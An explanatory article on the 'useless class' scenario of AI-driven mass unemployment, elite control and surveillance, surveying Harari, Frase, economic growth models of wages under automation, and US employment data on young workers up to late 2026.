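# The "useless class" scenario: mass unemployment through automation, elite control and AI surveillance

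## The scenario, its authors and its steps

The "useless class" scenario is a forecast about what happens to politics once machines do most paid work. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes most people's labour worthless, the few who own or control the AI lose their reasons to provide for everyone else, and automated surveillance and policing let those few suppress the unrest that follows. The name comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Homo Deus* appeared in English in 2016. In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from that book, Harari (2017) predicted a huge new class of people who would be unemployable because algorithms would do their jobs better. Wealth and power might then collect with "the tiny elite that owns the all-powerful algorithms". Harari also allowed for a version with no human owners, in which the law treats algorithms as persons, as it already treats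 companies, and lets them own property.

Harari (2020) said in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, a speech to the World Economic Forum, that members of the "useless class" would be useless to the economic and political system, not to their friends and family.

### Why no skill would be safe

People have long feared mechanisation, but so far they have found new work each time because there was always something humans did better. Harari accepts that record but denies that it is a law of nature. He argues that organisms, including humans, are assemblages of algorithms shaped by natural selection, and that the result of a calculation does not depend on what the calculator is made of. Two beads plus two beads make four whether the abacus is wood or iron. He concludes that nobody has grounds to assume that any human ability will always be beyond machines.

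The last premise is a conclusion from the other two. It concerns only what machines could eventually do, not when they will do it or whether they will be cheaper than hiring a person. The difference appears in one of Harari's own examples, a forecast by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne in which archaeologists are almost certain to keep their jobs, partly because archaeology makes too little money to be worth automating.

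Harari adds that specialisation makes people easier to replace. To replace a hunter-gatherer, a robot would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and bandage wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist does a much narrower range of work, so a machine has to outperform them only at that. Earlier machines competed with people mainly in manual work, so people could move to cognitive work. AI competes there too, and in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) writes that he knows of no third kind of skill people could turn to.

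Harari's main example in 2018 was chess. For several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of humans and computers still played better than computers alone. Then in December 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game in four hours, played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a 2016 world computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Harari infers that partnership between people and AI may also be temporary in policing, medicine and banking. Chess is limited evidence about those fields because it has fixed rules and an unambiguous result.

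Harari also describes a second route to uselessness, which would not require machines to be nearly as capable. New jobs keep appearing, but each lasts only a few years, and people cannot retrain fast enough. His example at Davos was a 50-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle and has to become a software engineer or a yoga teacher, then something else a decade later. In 2018 he wrote that a useless class might emerge by 2050, and he listed a shortage of jobs, poor education and a lack of "mental stamina" as causes. In this version human labour keeps its value, but some people can no longer do the kind of work employers want. This is closer to the familiar problem of laid-off miners and steelworkers than to the end of work.

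### From lost wages to lost power

The political part of the argument comes from Harari's account of why states began to look after ordinary people. In *Are we about to witness the most unequal societies in history*, a 2017 Guardian essay, he argues that states invested in mass health, education and welfare because industrial economies needed millions of healthy workers and industrial armies needed millions of loyal soldiers. The best armies now rely on small professional forces with drones and other high-tech equipment. If the civilian economy also comes to need fewer people, the state loses at least some of its incentive to spend on the population. Philstar's *A frightening world of tomorrow* (2019), a newspaper column on Harari's *Homo Deus*, summarises the book's blunter version of the argument, in which people who lose their economic and military usefulness also lose most of their value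 to the system.

The Guardian essay uses transport to illustrate the power that jobs give workers. Thousands of truck, taxi and bus drivers in Britain each hold a small share of the transport market. They can form unions, and if the government does something they dislike, they can strike and bring transport to a halt. If one corporation's algorithm controlled every vehicle, a handful of billionaires would hold the market share and power that the drivers once had.

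Harari expects the result to differ between countries. He told the journalist Derek Thompson (2017), in *The Post-Human World*, that Scandinavian states might go on providing welfare out of habit, and that he worried more about Nigeria, South Africa and China, where governments had provided services mostly to make the country richer. He also credits the equality of the twentieth century partly to humanism, liberalism and socialism, as well as to factories and armies. If those ideas helped bring about equality, they may continue to support it after factories stop hiring.

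In his 2018 essay, Harari adds the means of control to the scenario and makes two distinct claims, the first of which is about efficiency. He treats democracy and dictatorship as rival ways of processing information. Democracies spread the work across many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate it in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process all the information, which is partly why Soviet planners made bad decisions. Machine learning improves with more data, so a government that ignores privacy and pools the records of a billion people should get better algorithms than one that holds partial records on a million. Centralisation, once a handicap for dictatorships, might then become an advantage. This is conjecture, and Harari offers no measurement of the effect.

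The other claim is that the technology that makes people economically irrelevant also makes them easier to watch. Harari's example was the West Bank, where he described Israeli forces using microphones, cameras, drones and spy software, with algorithms to sort the results, so that few soldiers could control about 2.5 million Palestinians. He also described security forces arresting a labourer in 2017 because translation software had mistranslated "Good morning" as "Hurt them". The Palestinians in this example are under military occupation and did not lose their political power by losing their jobs, so the example is evidence about surveillance but not about its link to automation.

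Harari's confidence in this scenario has varied less than headlines suggest. Smith reported in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* that Harari called the division "a distant possibility" at a London talk in 2016. At Davos, Harari said he was describing possibilities, not making a prophecy.

### Frase and "exterminism"

The harshest version of the scenario is older than *Homo Deus*. In *Four Futures*, an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Peter Frase (2011) assumes that the economy no longer needs human labour and asks what kind of society results. His answer depends on whether resources are abundant or scarce, and whether people are equal or live under an elite. A society of equals arrives at communism if resources are abundant and a planned socialism if they are scarce. A society under an elite arrives at exterminism if resources are scarce and, if they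 are abundant, at what he calls rentism, in which owners live off licence fees for designs and patents.

Frase argues that capitalists and workers have always had opposed interests but also needed each other, and that robots end the capitalists' need for workers. The poor remain, however, and the rich fear that the poor will seize their wealth. The rich can buy them off with welfare, but that uses up scarce resources and invites further demands. They can withdraw behind walls guarded by drones and private contractors, but the danger outside persists. Frase concludes that the remaining option is to kill the poor. In the later book of the same name, which Szetela reviewed, he describes the poor in such a world as "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

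This argument depends heavily on scarcity. Where goods are plentiful, feeding everyone else costs the rich very little, and Frase himself says that buying people off can work if resources are not too tight. In his rentist society, the owners even have a selfish reason to hand out money, since someone has to pay the licence fees, though each owner would prefer the others to bear the cost. So anyone who expects AI to bring enormous abundance has a reason to doubt exterminism, whatever they think about jobs. Frase also presented exterminism as one of four ideal types rather than as a prediction, and P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day Four Futures by Peter Frase* quotes his description of the method as "deliberately hyperbolic".

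### The "permanent underclass"

In the AI industry, the idea is known as the "permanent underclass". The word "underclass" came into wider use in the United States in the 1960s, to describe factory workers whom postwar automation had left behind. According to *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now*, a blog post by the audience-research company Pulsar, people in technology began using the longer phrase during 2025 in conversation, internal emails and group chats. The theory became associated with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, although he seems never to have used the phrase in public.

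The journalist Jasmine Sun brought the theory to a general readership on 30 April 2026 in a guest essay for The New York Times, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass* (Sun, 2026). As she describes it, people have a limited time to build wealth before capable robots arrive together with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all paid work. After that, class positions freeze. The rich have machines to do their bidding, and everyone else lives on "welfare scraps".

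Sun told the political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass*, that the phrase "permanent underclass" is in many ways a meme, and that she would not call it the sincere belief of most people in Silicon Valley. Most of her contacts expected a milder but still bleak outcome, in which AI by default raises inequality and makes it harder to move up. After more than 50 interviews, Sun repeated in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme case.

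Some company heads come close to it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in January 2026 of an "unemployed or very-low-wage" underclass that would begin with people of lower intellectual ability and grow as AI improved. He had earlier told the news site Axios that democracy depends on the average person having leverage by creating economic value, which is Harari's point about the drivers. In March 2026, Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, instead feared that the country could "blow up politically" and that nobody in his position would make money if it did. His fear assumes that the rich cannot simply contain unrest.

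These opinions are limited evidence about the future. The people who hold them see new systems early, but they tend to know only one occupation well, programming, and Sun thinks this leads them to misjudge the others. Few jobs are like programming, where models can learn from enormous amounts of public code, most of what a worker needs to know about a project is on the computer, and anyone can check whether a program runs. Marketing seems a poor explanation for their pessimism, since Sun's sources were more pessimistic in private and became optimistic when she turned on the microphone.

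### Terms that the argument depends on

Harari's distinction between unemployed and unemployable matters when reading unemployment statistics. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. People who have given up looking are outside the labour force, so the unemployment rate leaves them out. In an invented town of 100 adults, where 60 work and 4 are looking for work, the rate is 4 out of 64, or about 6%. If ten workers lose their jobs and keep looking, the rate rises to about 22%. If the same ten give up, it rises only to about 7%, although a sixth of the jobs have gone. A true useless class would mostly consist of people who had given up looking, so a moderate unemployment rate could not rule one out, and the share of adults in work would be a better guide.

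The labour share is the part of national income that people earn from work rather than from owning capital. It can fall while everyone keeps a job, if profits grow faster than pay. Sun reports that most economic research supports the prediction that the labour share would fall under mass automation, which is much more modest than predicting mass joblessness.

"Elite" covers at least three groups: owners of the main AI systems, owners of other capital, and those who command the state's armed force. They may not be the same people or want the same things. Harari told his wealthy audience at Davos that a total surveillance regime would watch its own upper ranks most closely, as Stalin's did, and urged them to oppose such a regime for that reason.

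### The argument in five steps

Put together, these claims form a chain. It is a composite, and none of the authors predicts the whole of it.

1. Labour loses its value. AI does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people do. Harari argues for this, while Frase assumes it in order to ask what comes next.

2. Mass joblessness follows. Most adults have no paid work, and new occupations do not absorb them. Harari says this might happen. Amodei's warning leaves room for people who still work, for very little.

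3. Those in power lose their reasons to provide for the rest. Harari says so in the Guardian essay, except perhaps for countries with a long welfare tradition, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine later made a related claim under the name "intelligence curse". Yet the *Homo Deus* extract points the other way. There Harari thinks it will probably be feasible to feed and support people who do nothing, and what troubles him is how to keep them content. He suggests drugs and computer games. Nobody in that passage needs policing.

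4. Surveillance and automated force contain unrest. Harari's 2018 essay supplies the surveillance. Frase supplies the force, as the economist Noah Smith has done in writing about robot armies. Sun's account of the permanent underclass has neither; its members live on welfare.

5. The arrangement becomes lasting. In the industry's version, class positions freeze because nobody can earn a way up. Harari adds biology: if only the rich can afford to enhance their bodies and minds, the classes could become castes. Frase disagrees about stability, since he thinks that both welfare and walls eventually fail.

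The chain was still drawing objections in December 2026, when a writer for the Chinese finance account 格隆 (Gelong, 2026) asked in the commentary *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A frightening concept is going round Silicon Valley") why today's elites think they will be spared. The writer argued that AI erodes all the sources of their power, which are privileged information, control of distribution and the size of their organisations, and compared them to the European aristocrats who lost control of armies and land after the First World War. This is a fair objection to the idea that the same people will stay on top. It is a weaker objection to step 5 in general, because by the writer's own reasoning power passes to new holders.

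### Why the steps need separate judgements

Each step after the first depends on those before it, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of each step's probability given the earlier ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that step 1 has a probability of 60% and that, if the earlier steps have happened, mass joblessness has a probability of 70%, the loss of reasons to provide 50%, successful repression 50% and permanence 40%. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 4%, even though four of the five steps have at least even odds. If each step had a probability of 90%, the chain would have a probability of 59%.

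The arithmetic can also understate the risk. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and the steps may share a cause. AI good enough to replace most workers may also be good enough to replace most police officers, in which case repression is likelier after step 1 than it looks today. A low probability for the full chain also doesn't mean that its parts are unlikely or harmless. Mass joblessness with decent welfare would transform a society even if nobody used drones against protesters, and a government can use AI to repress people who all have jobs.

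The steps also need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can use hiring figures to test whether AI displaces workers, but not to find out what a government would do with people it no longer needed. Likewise, a study finding that cameras reduce protest would not show whether employers will still want human labour.

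## Under what conditions human labour loses its market value

Harari's argument covers only what machines could eventually do, but employers also compare costs. Human labour would lose its market value only if machines could do nearly all paid work and did it for less than people need to earn to live. Economists have modelled both conditions, but nobody has observed an economy with AGI, so the models' predictions about one are only as reliable as their assumptions.

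### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most of these models treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of making a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Either people or machines can do each of these tasks. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which affects the demand for labour in two opposite ways. People lose the tasks that machines take over (the displacement effect), but production also becomes cheaper and expands, so employers want more of the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect).

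Total pay is the value of output multiplied by the labour share. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. If an industry produces $100 million a year and people do 60% of the tasks, they earn $60 million. If new machines then reduce people's share of the tasks to 50%, output has to rise by 20% to keep total pay at $60 million. A 10% rise in output would leave total pay at $55 million, while a 30% rise would bring it to $65 million. A machine only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces can therefore be worse for labour than a far more productive one, because it displaces as many people but adds little output.

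Automation shrinks the set of old tasks left to people, but new technology has also created tasks that people did better than machines. In the nineteenth century these included the work of engineers, machinists, conductors and managers. Around 1900, about 40% of American workers farmed, compared with under 2% today, and factories and offices employed the people farms no longer needed (Fortune, 2026). Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. They credit such new tasks for the rapid wage growth and stable labour share of the past. But even before modern AI, in the three decades before their paper, automation displaced workers faster, new tasks appeared more slowly, and growth in total US pay slowed sharply.

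In this model, new tasks go to people because people are assumed to be better at them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, question whether people would stay better. They divide work into much smaller units, close to basic functions of the brain, and argue that a new job only recombines old units. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a desired output, writing an instruction, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before generative AI existed. If machines could do every unit, they could do a new job as soon as it appeared. History can't rule this out, because every earlier machine could do only some of the units.

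### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

Even then, people might keep well-paid jobs. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) bases this claim on comparative advantage, which means being good at something relative to the other things you could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent on deals is worth more than an hour spent typing. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. It therefore makes sense to use it for engineering and let the doctor see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

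The same reasoning puts a ceiling on what people can charge. Suppose a unit of machine time earns $500 in its best use and could instead replace ten hours of clerical work. Moving the machine to clerical work gives up $500 to save ten hours of wages, so an employer will prefer people as long as they cost less than $50 an hour. If machine time becomes so plentiful that the best other use of one more unit earns only $5, the ceiling falls to $0.50 an hour. People still have a comparative advantage in clerical work, but they are economically redundant because nobody could live on the pay.

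In general, the hourly wage cannot exceed the cost of the machine time that would replace an hour of the work, unless buyers prefer a person. As a formula, w ≤ p × m, where w is the hourly wage, p is what a unit of machine time earns elsewhere, and m is the number of units that would replace an hour of human work. If m is one tenth, for example, the wage can be at most a tenth of p. More hardware tends to lower p, and better software lowers m. Pay can also be well below this limit if many displaced people compete for the same work.

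Smith responds to the objection that computing power will become too cheap for its opportunity cost to matter. He argues that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI for minor work keeps rising without limit. This is the weakest part of his argument. The opportunity cost depends on what the last unit of machine time earns, not on the total value of all the units. Water, for example, is essential to life but cheap where it is plentiful. For the opportunity cost to keep rising, valuable new uses for AI would have to appear faster than computing power grows, and Smith gives no evidence that they will.

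### What growth models predict

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do all tasks, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises exponentially over time. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output. Labour is scarce and wages are high as long as there are enough tasks that only people can do and plenty of capital for them to work with. Once too few of those tasks remain to occupy everyone, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

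With the capital stock at the start of the simulations, the model reaches that point when about 82% of tasks are automated. The wage would by then be nearly two thirds below its starting level, which is what "collapse" means in this model. Building more capital postpones the collapse, because adding machines increases the demand for people to do the tasks that machines can't. Wages therefore depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

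| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

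The 20-year and 5-year periods come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the model is not evidence that AGI is near. If some hard tasks always remain, then with the model's parameters wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. That limit is high because capital in the model can grow by 18% a year once machines do almost everything. If factories and power plants took longer to build, slower automation would be enough to make wages fall.

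Two extensions of the model change the outlook for labour in opposite directions. In the first, Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of national income. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. In the second, AI automates research as well as production, which raises the returns to everything, including labour.

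*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines where an economy with AGI ends up. It assumes that computers can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which an economy can grow without. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may also keep part of the supplementary work. The wage ceiling applies in both cases, and people in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise employers would replace them.

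In this model, the price of computing power and the ceiling on pay both settle at constant levels, while the economy keeps growing as the supply of computers grows. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, even though wages do not. If AI also advances science, Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise along with productivity, but labour's share still falls towards zero.

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the market must pay them at least that much. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power, and labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs in his model. Korinek and Suh's workers start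 with a large stock of machines, which makes their labour valuable, and they lose that advantage once the machines can run without them. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. The proof also covers only total wages, so some workers can lose heavily while others gain, particularly if computing power is plentiful and each new algorithm replaces a whole skill at once.

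Restrepo's own figures suggest that computing power could be scarce for some time. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all those computers would equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. That would leave a lot of work for several billion people. However, the comparison favours humans, because the capacity estimate is from 2023 and a machine does not need a whole brain's worth of computation to process an invoice. In the long run, he thinks capacity could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and human brains would then add very little to the total.

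Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, consider who would receive the income that no longer goes to workers. They assume full automation without predicting when it will happen. In their account, capital and labour have always complemented each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this account for the United States. If robots can swing the hammers, more capital no longer has this effect. Owners can keep reinvesting without running short of workers, and capital's share of income, which has ranged between 20% and 40% in developed countries, rises towards 100%.

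Inequality would rise sharply because people own capital much less equally than they earn wages. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that income inequality would rise at least to the level of wealth inequality and perhaps to 0.95. The highest figure on record for a country's income inequality is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Much of what poorer Americans own is housing, which would gain little from AI, and 42% of Americans own no shares. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with underused workers.

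All of this concerns labour's share of income, which can fall without total pay falling. If the share fell from 60% to 3% while the economy grew twentyfold, total pay would be unchanged, though workers would be far poorer than the owners of AI.

### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. He agrees with Smith that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, but argues that this only shows that both sides gain from trade, and that people's gain could be too small to buy food.

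Barnett starts from a standard production function, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L and capital K. If AGI can do anything a worker can, running more of it amounts to adding workers. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and AGI multiplies the effective workforce by 100 while factories, roads and other physical capital stay the same, wages fall by 84%. If physical capital also grows a hundredfold, wages do not fall. Barnett thinks the effective workforce is likely to grow faster than physical capital at first, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would be a monumental project.

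Barnett's long-run argument depends on land and energy. If land accounts for 10% of income, labour for 55% and capital for 35%, then a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital on the same land lowers wages by about 37%. A 58% improvement in technology would cancel that fall, so Barnett thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years after AGI. He expects them to decline eventually because technology cannot improve forever. Even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The argument is convincing about the distant future but gives little support to odds over 20 or 100 years, which remain a guess.

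Barnett identifies a real difference between poverty under AGI and the poverty that was normal before the Industrial Revolution. When only people work, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers die and the survivors can demand higher wages. With AGI, wages can stay below subsistence, because machines can replace the workers who die, and employers need pay people no more than the machines cost to run.

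Smith accepts part of this. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they still lost that work when cars arrived, because the urban land and human care they needed had more profitable uses. People likewise compete with AI for energy. Smith's optimism therefore depends on the amount of AI being limited by something people do not need, such as chip factories. He cites as evidence Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only ever said good jobs were possible, and that the danger was AI taking the land and energy people need.

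Smith and Barnett disagree mainly about which resource will run short first. If chips do, computing power stays expensive and human work keeps some value. If land or energy does, AI and people bid for the same resources, and AI can outbid people. Smith adds that governments would not let AI owners starve everyone else. This political claim may be right, but it assumes that governments will still have reasons to protect people whose labour they do not need, which contradicts step 3 of the scenario.

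Low wages need not mean low incomes. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. Its authors' company works on automating labour, so they have an interest in this conclusion. For the many people who own little or nothing, income beyond wages would depend on what others choose to give them.

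### Work that machines might leave to people

Physical work looks safer than office work for now. Korinek and Suh point out that walking over uneven ground is effortless for people but takes a machine a great deal of computation. Robots have welded, painted and assembled for decades in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit them. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. There is much less evidence that robots can work at a competitive cost in homes, on building sites or in hospitals, where the surroundings vary.

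Once a robot can do a physical job, its hourly cost caps the wage. A hypothetical robot that costs $50,000 and lasts 25,000 working hours costs $2 an hour, plus electricity, repairs and software. Even at half a person's speed, it would limit pay for the same work to little more than $4 an hour. Physical work therefore protects wages only until capable robots exist and factories can build enough of them. Building enough could take years, even if capable robots arrived suddenly.

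Human labour keeps its market value longer in services where customers want a human, because a better machine does not remove that preference. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicts that spending will move to what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what people pay for. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* describes some experimental support. People were willing to pay about twice as much for an identical good after learning that some others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In follow-up work, AI involvement in making a product greatly reduced that premium, because buyers thought AI could easily make more. However, these experiments concern demand for exclusive goods, which may not create jobs for most of a population.

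Trammell's later essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), begins with a strong case for human services. In its example, machine-made goods can give people up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. As machine-made goods multiply, doubling them again eventually adds less satisfaction than one more concert, so people spend nearly all their extra money on concerts. Labour's share of income can then rise towards 100%, even though human services provide less of people's total satisfaction than machine-made goods do.

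He doubts that this will happen. Human services take up the customer's time, and customers give up more by spending a dull evening with a human performer when the alternative is spectacular. Inventors also keep finding new goods. Coca-Cola Original had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because growing demand went to new drinks as well as the old one. The starting point is also small, with pay in arts, entertainment and recreation at less than 0.6% of US GDP. Chess supports the other side, since people pay more in total to watch humans play than to watch much stronger programs. But chess pays only a few players well, and an economy in which a few stars earned most of the wages would still leave almost everyone else redundant.

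The preference for human workers may also be weaker where the stakes are high. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most parents probably would not. A preference for human waiters or musicians seems more likely to last, because a slightly worse meal or song does little harm.

Legal requirements can reserve work for people even where customers would choose a machine. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything, provided there are enough of these jobs. There may be too few, because a country needs few judges, and a law that requires only a human signature could let one person sign for the work of a hundred machines. Legislators can also repeal the requirement.

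The last source of demand for human labour is the owners of capital, and even a small number of them could be enough. Smith imagines an economy so rich that people readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. If such an economy were 100 times larger than today's and its owners spent just 1% of their income on human services, they would spend as much as today's entire economy produces. Trammell objects that the rich can compete for status in other ways, by buying sports teams and rocket companies or just by being the richest. Over time, wealth would collect with those who prefer to invest. Economics does not guarantee that the owners' demand would support billions of workers. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

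### How far AI has come by late 2026

AI in December 2026 meets the capability condition for a growing part of programming and other work done entirely on a computer. The leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do not yet do nearly all paid work, and they can do many of the tasks in a job without being able to replace the person who holds it. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of radiologists. A 2024 study found that algorithms had surpassed them at reading chest X-rays, but radiologists also talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. Language models can attempt some of these tasks too, so radiologists may not be needed for them for long.

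Forecasts of full automation vary widely. In a large 2023 survey that Trammell cites, AI researchers gave a median date soon after 2100 for the full automation of labour. AI agents could not yet do much useful work when the survey was taken, and some forecasters now expect AI to match experts at nearly every cognitive task within a few years. These forecasts are not directly comparable, because the survey asked about all occupations, including physical ones that AI could not do without robots.

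The laboratories' own economic work is more cautious than some of their executives' warnings. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while employment moves to other occupations, where pay grows faster than it otherwise would. Office workers would be severely harmed, but they would be far from a useless class. This outcome also depends on other occupations being able to absorb them, and the scenario gives no evidence about how soon robots could do that work too.

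## What employment data show up to late 2026

American employment data up to late 2026 show no mass joblessness from AI. They do show employers hiring fewer young people into the occupations where AI is most useful, but economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

The US figures for November 2026 were mixed. Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised job growth for September and October down by 78,000. According to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), unemployment fell for what economists call the wrong reason, which is that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year.

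In *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, Carbonaro (2026) reports that 6.9 million people were unemployed, down from 7.8 million a year before. The labour force shrank by about as much, 1 million people, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. On balance, unemployment fell because people left the labour force.

Whether this matters for the useless-class scenario depends on who left the labour force. Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, points to an ageing workforce and reduced immigration, and American Action Forum's *The Mystery of the Missing Workers* adds low fertility and deportations. Under those conditions, the economy needs almost no new jobs to keep the unemployment rate steady. People giving up because nobody will hire them could be evidence that machines have made workers redundant, but retirement and emigration are not. The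 unemployment rate excludes both those who give up and those who retire, as well as graduates who fail to find a first job and go back to university.

Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want to work already have jobs. But hourly wages rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose about 3.7%. This gives some reason to doubt his view, because employers short of workers would normally have to raise pay faster.

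### Young workers in exposed occupations

When employers fire few people and hire few, most of the harm falls on newcomers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about them. The three Stanford economists first published their results in August 2025 and revised them a year later. They use payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms with over 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

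AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is used for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use GPT-4's estimates of how susceptible each task in an occupation is to language models. They then sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. As a second measure, they use Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do.

Across all ages, the data show no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the sample as a whole and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

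Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who held exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. The study's headline figure is the 19% shortfall between 110 and 89, up from 15% in July 2025. It does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss.

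Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results monthly, reports that employment has fallen sharply among the youngest software developers and customer service representatives but grown among those in their mid-thirties and older. Among home health aides, whose work has little exposure to AI, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

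The decline comes from employers hiring fewer people. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) also found fewer people entering junior roles, as did Tucker (2026) using US government records. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says that researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in Britain.

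Employment trends also differ by how people use AI. Anthropic classifies requests by whether people hand over a whole task (automation) or work on it with the model (collaboration). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. Collaboration was not associated with lower growth in this group, and it was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This may be because language models are good at applying knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. They are worse at what people learn through years of practice.

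Base pay, by contrast, has changed by similar amounts in jobs more and less exposed to AI, even for new hires. This does not fully fit the theory that cheap machines cap wages. Employers may prefer to reduce hiring before cutting pay, or the effects on pay of automating easy tasks and automating expert tasks may cancel out. The pay data also exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

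### How much of the gap comes from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and any of those differences could have hurt young workers at the same time.

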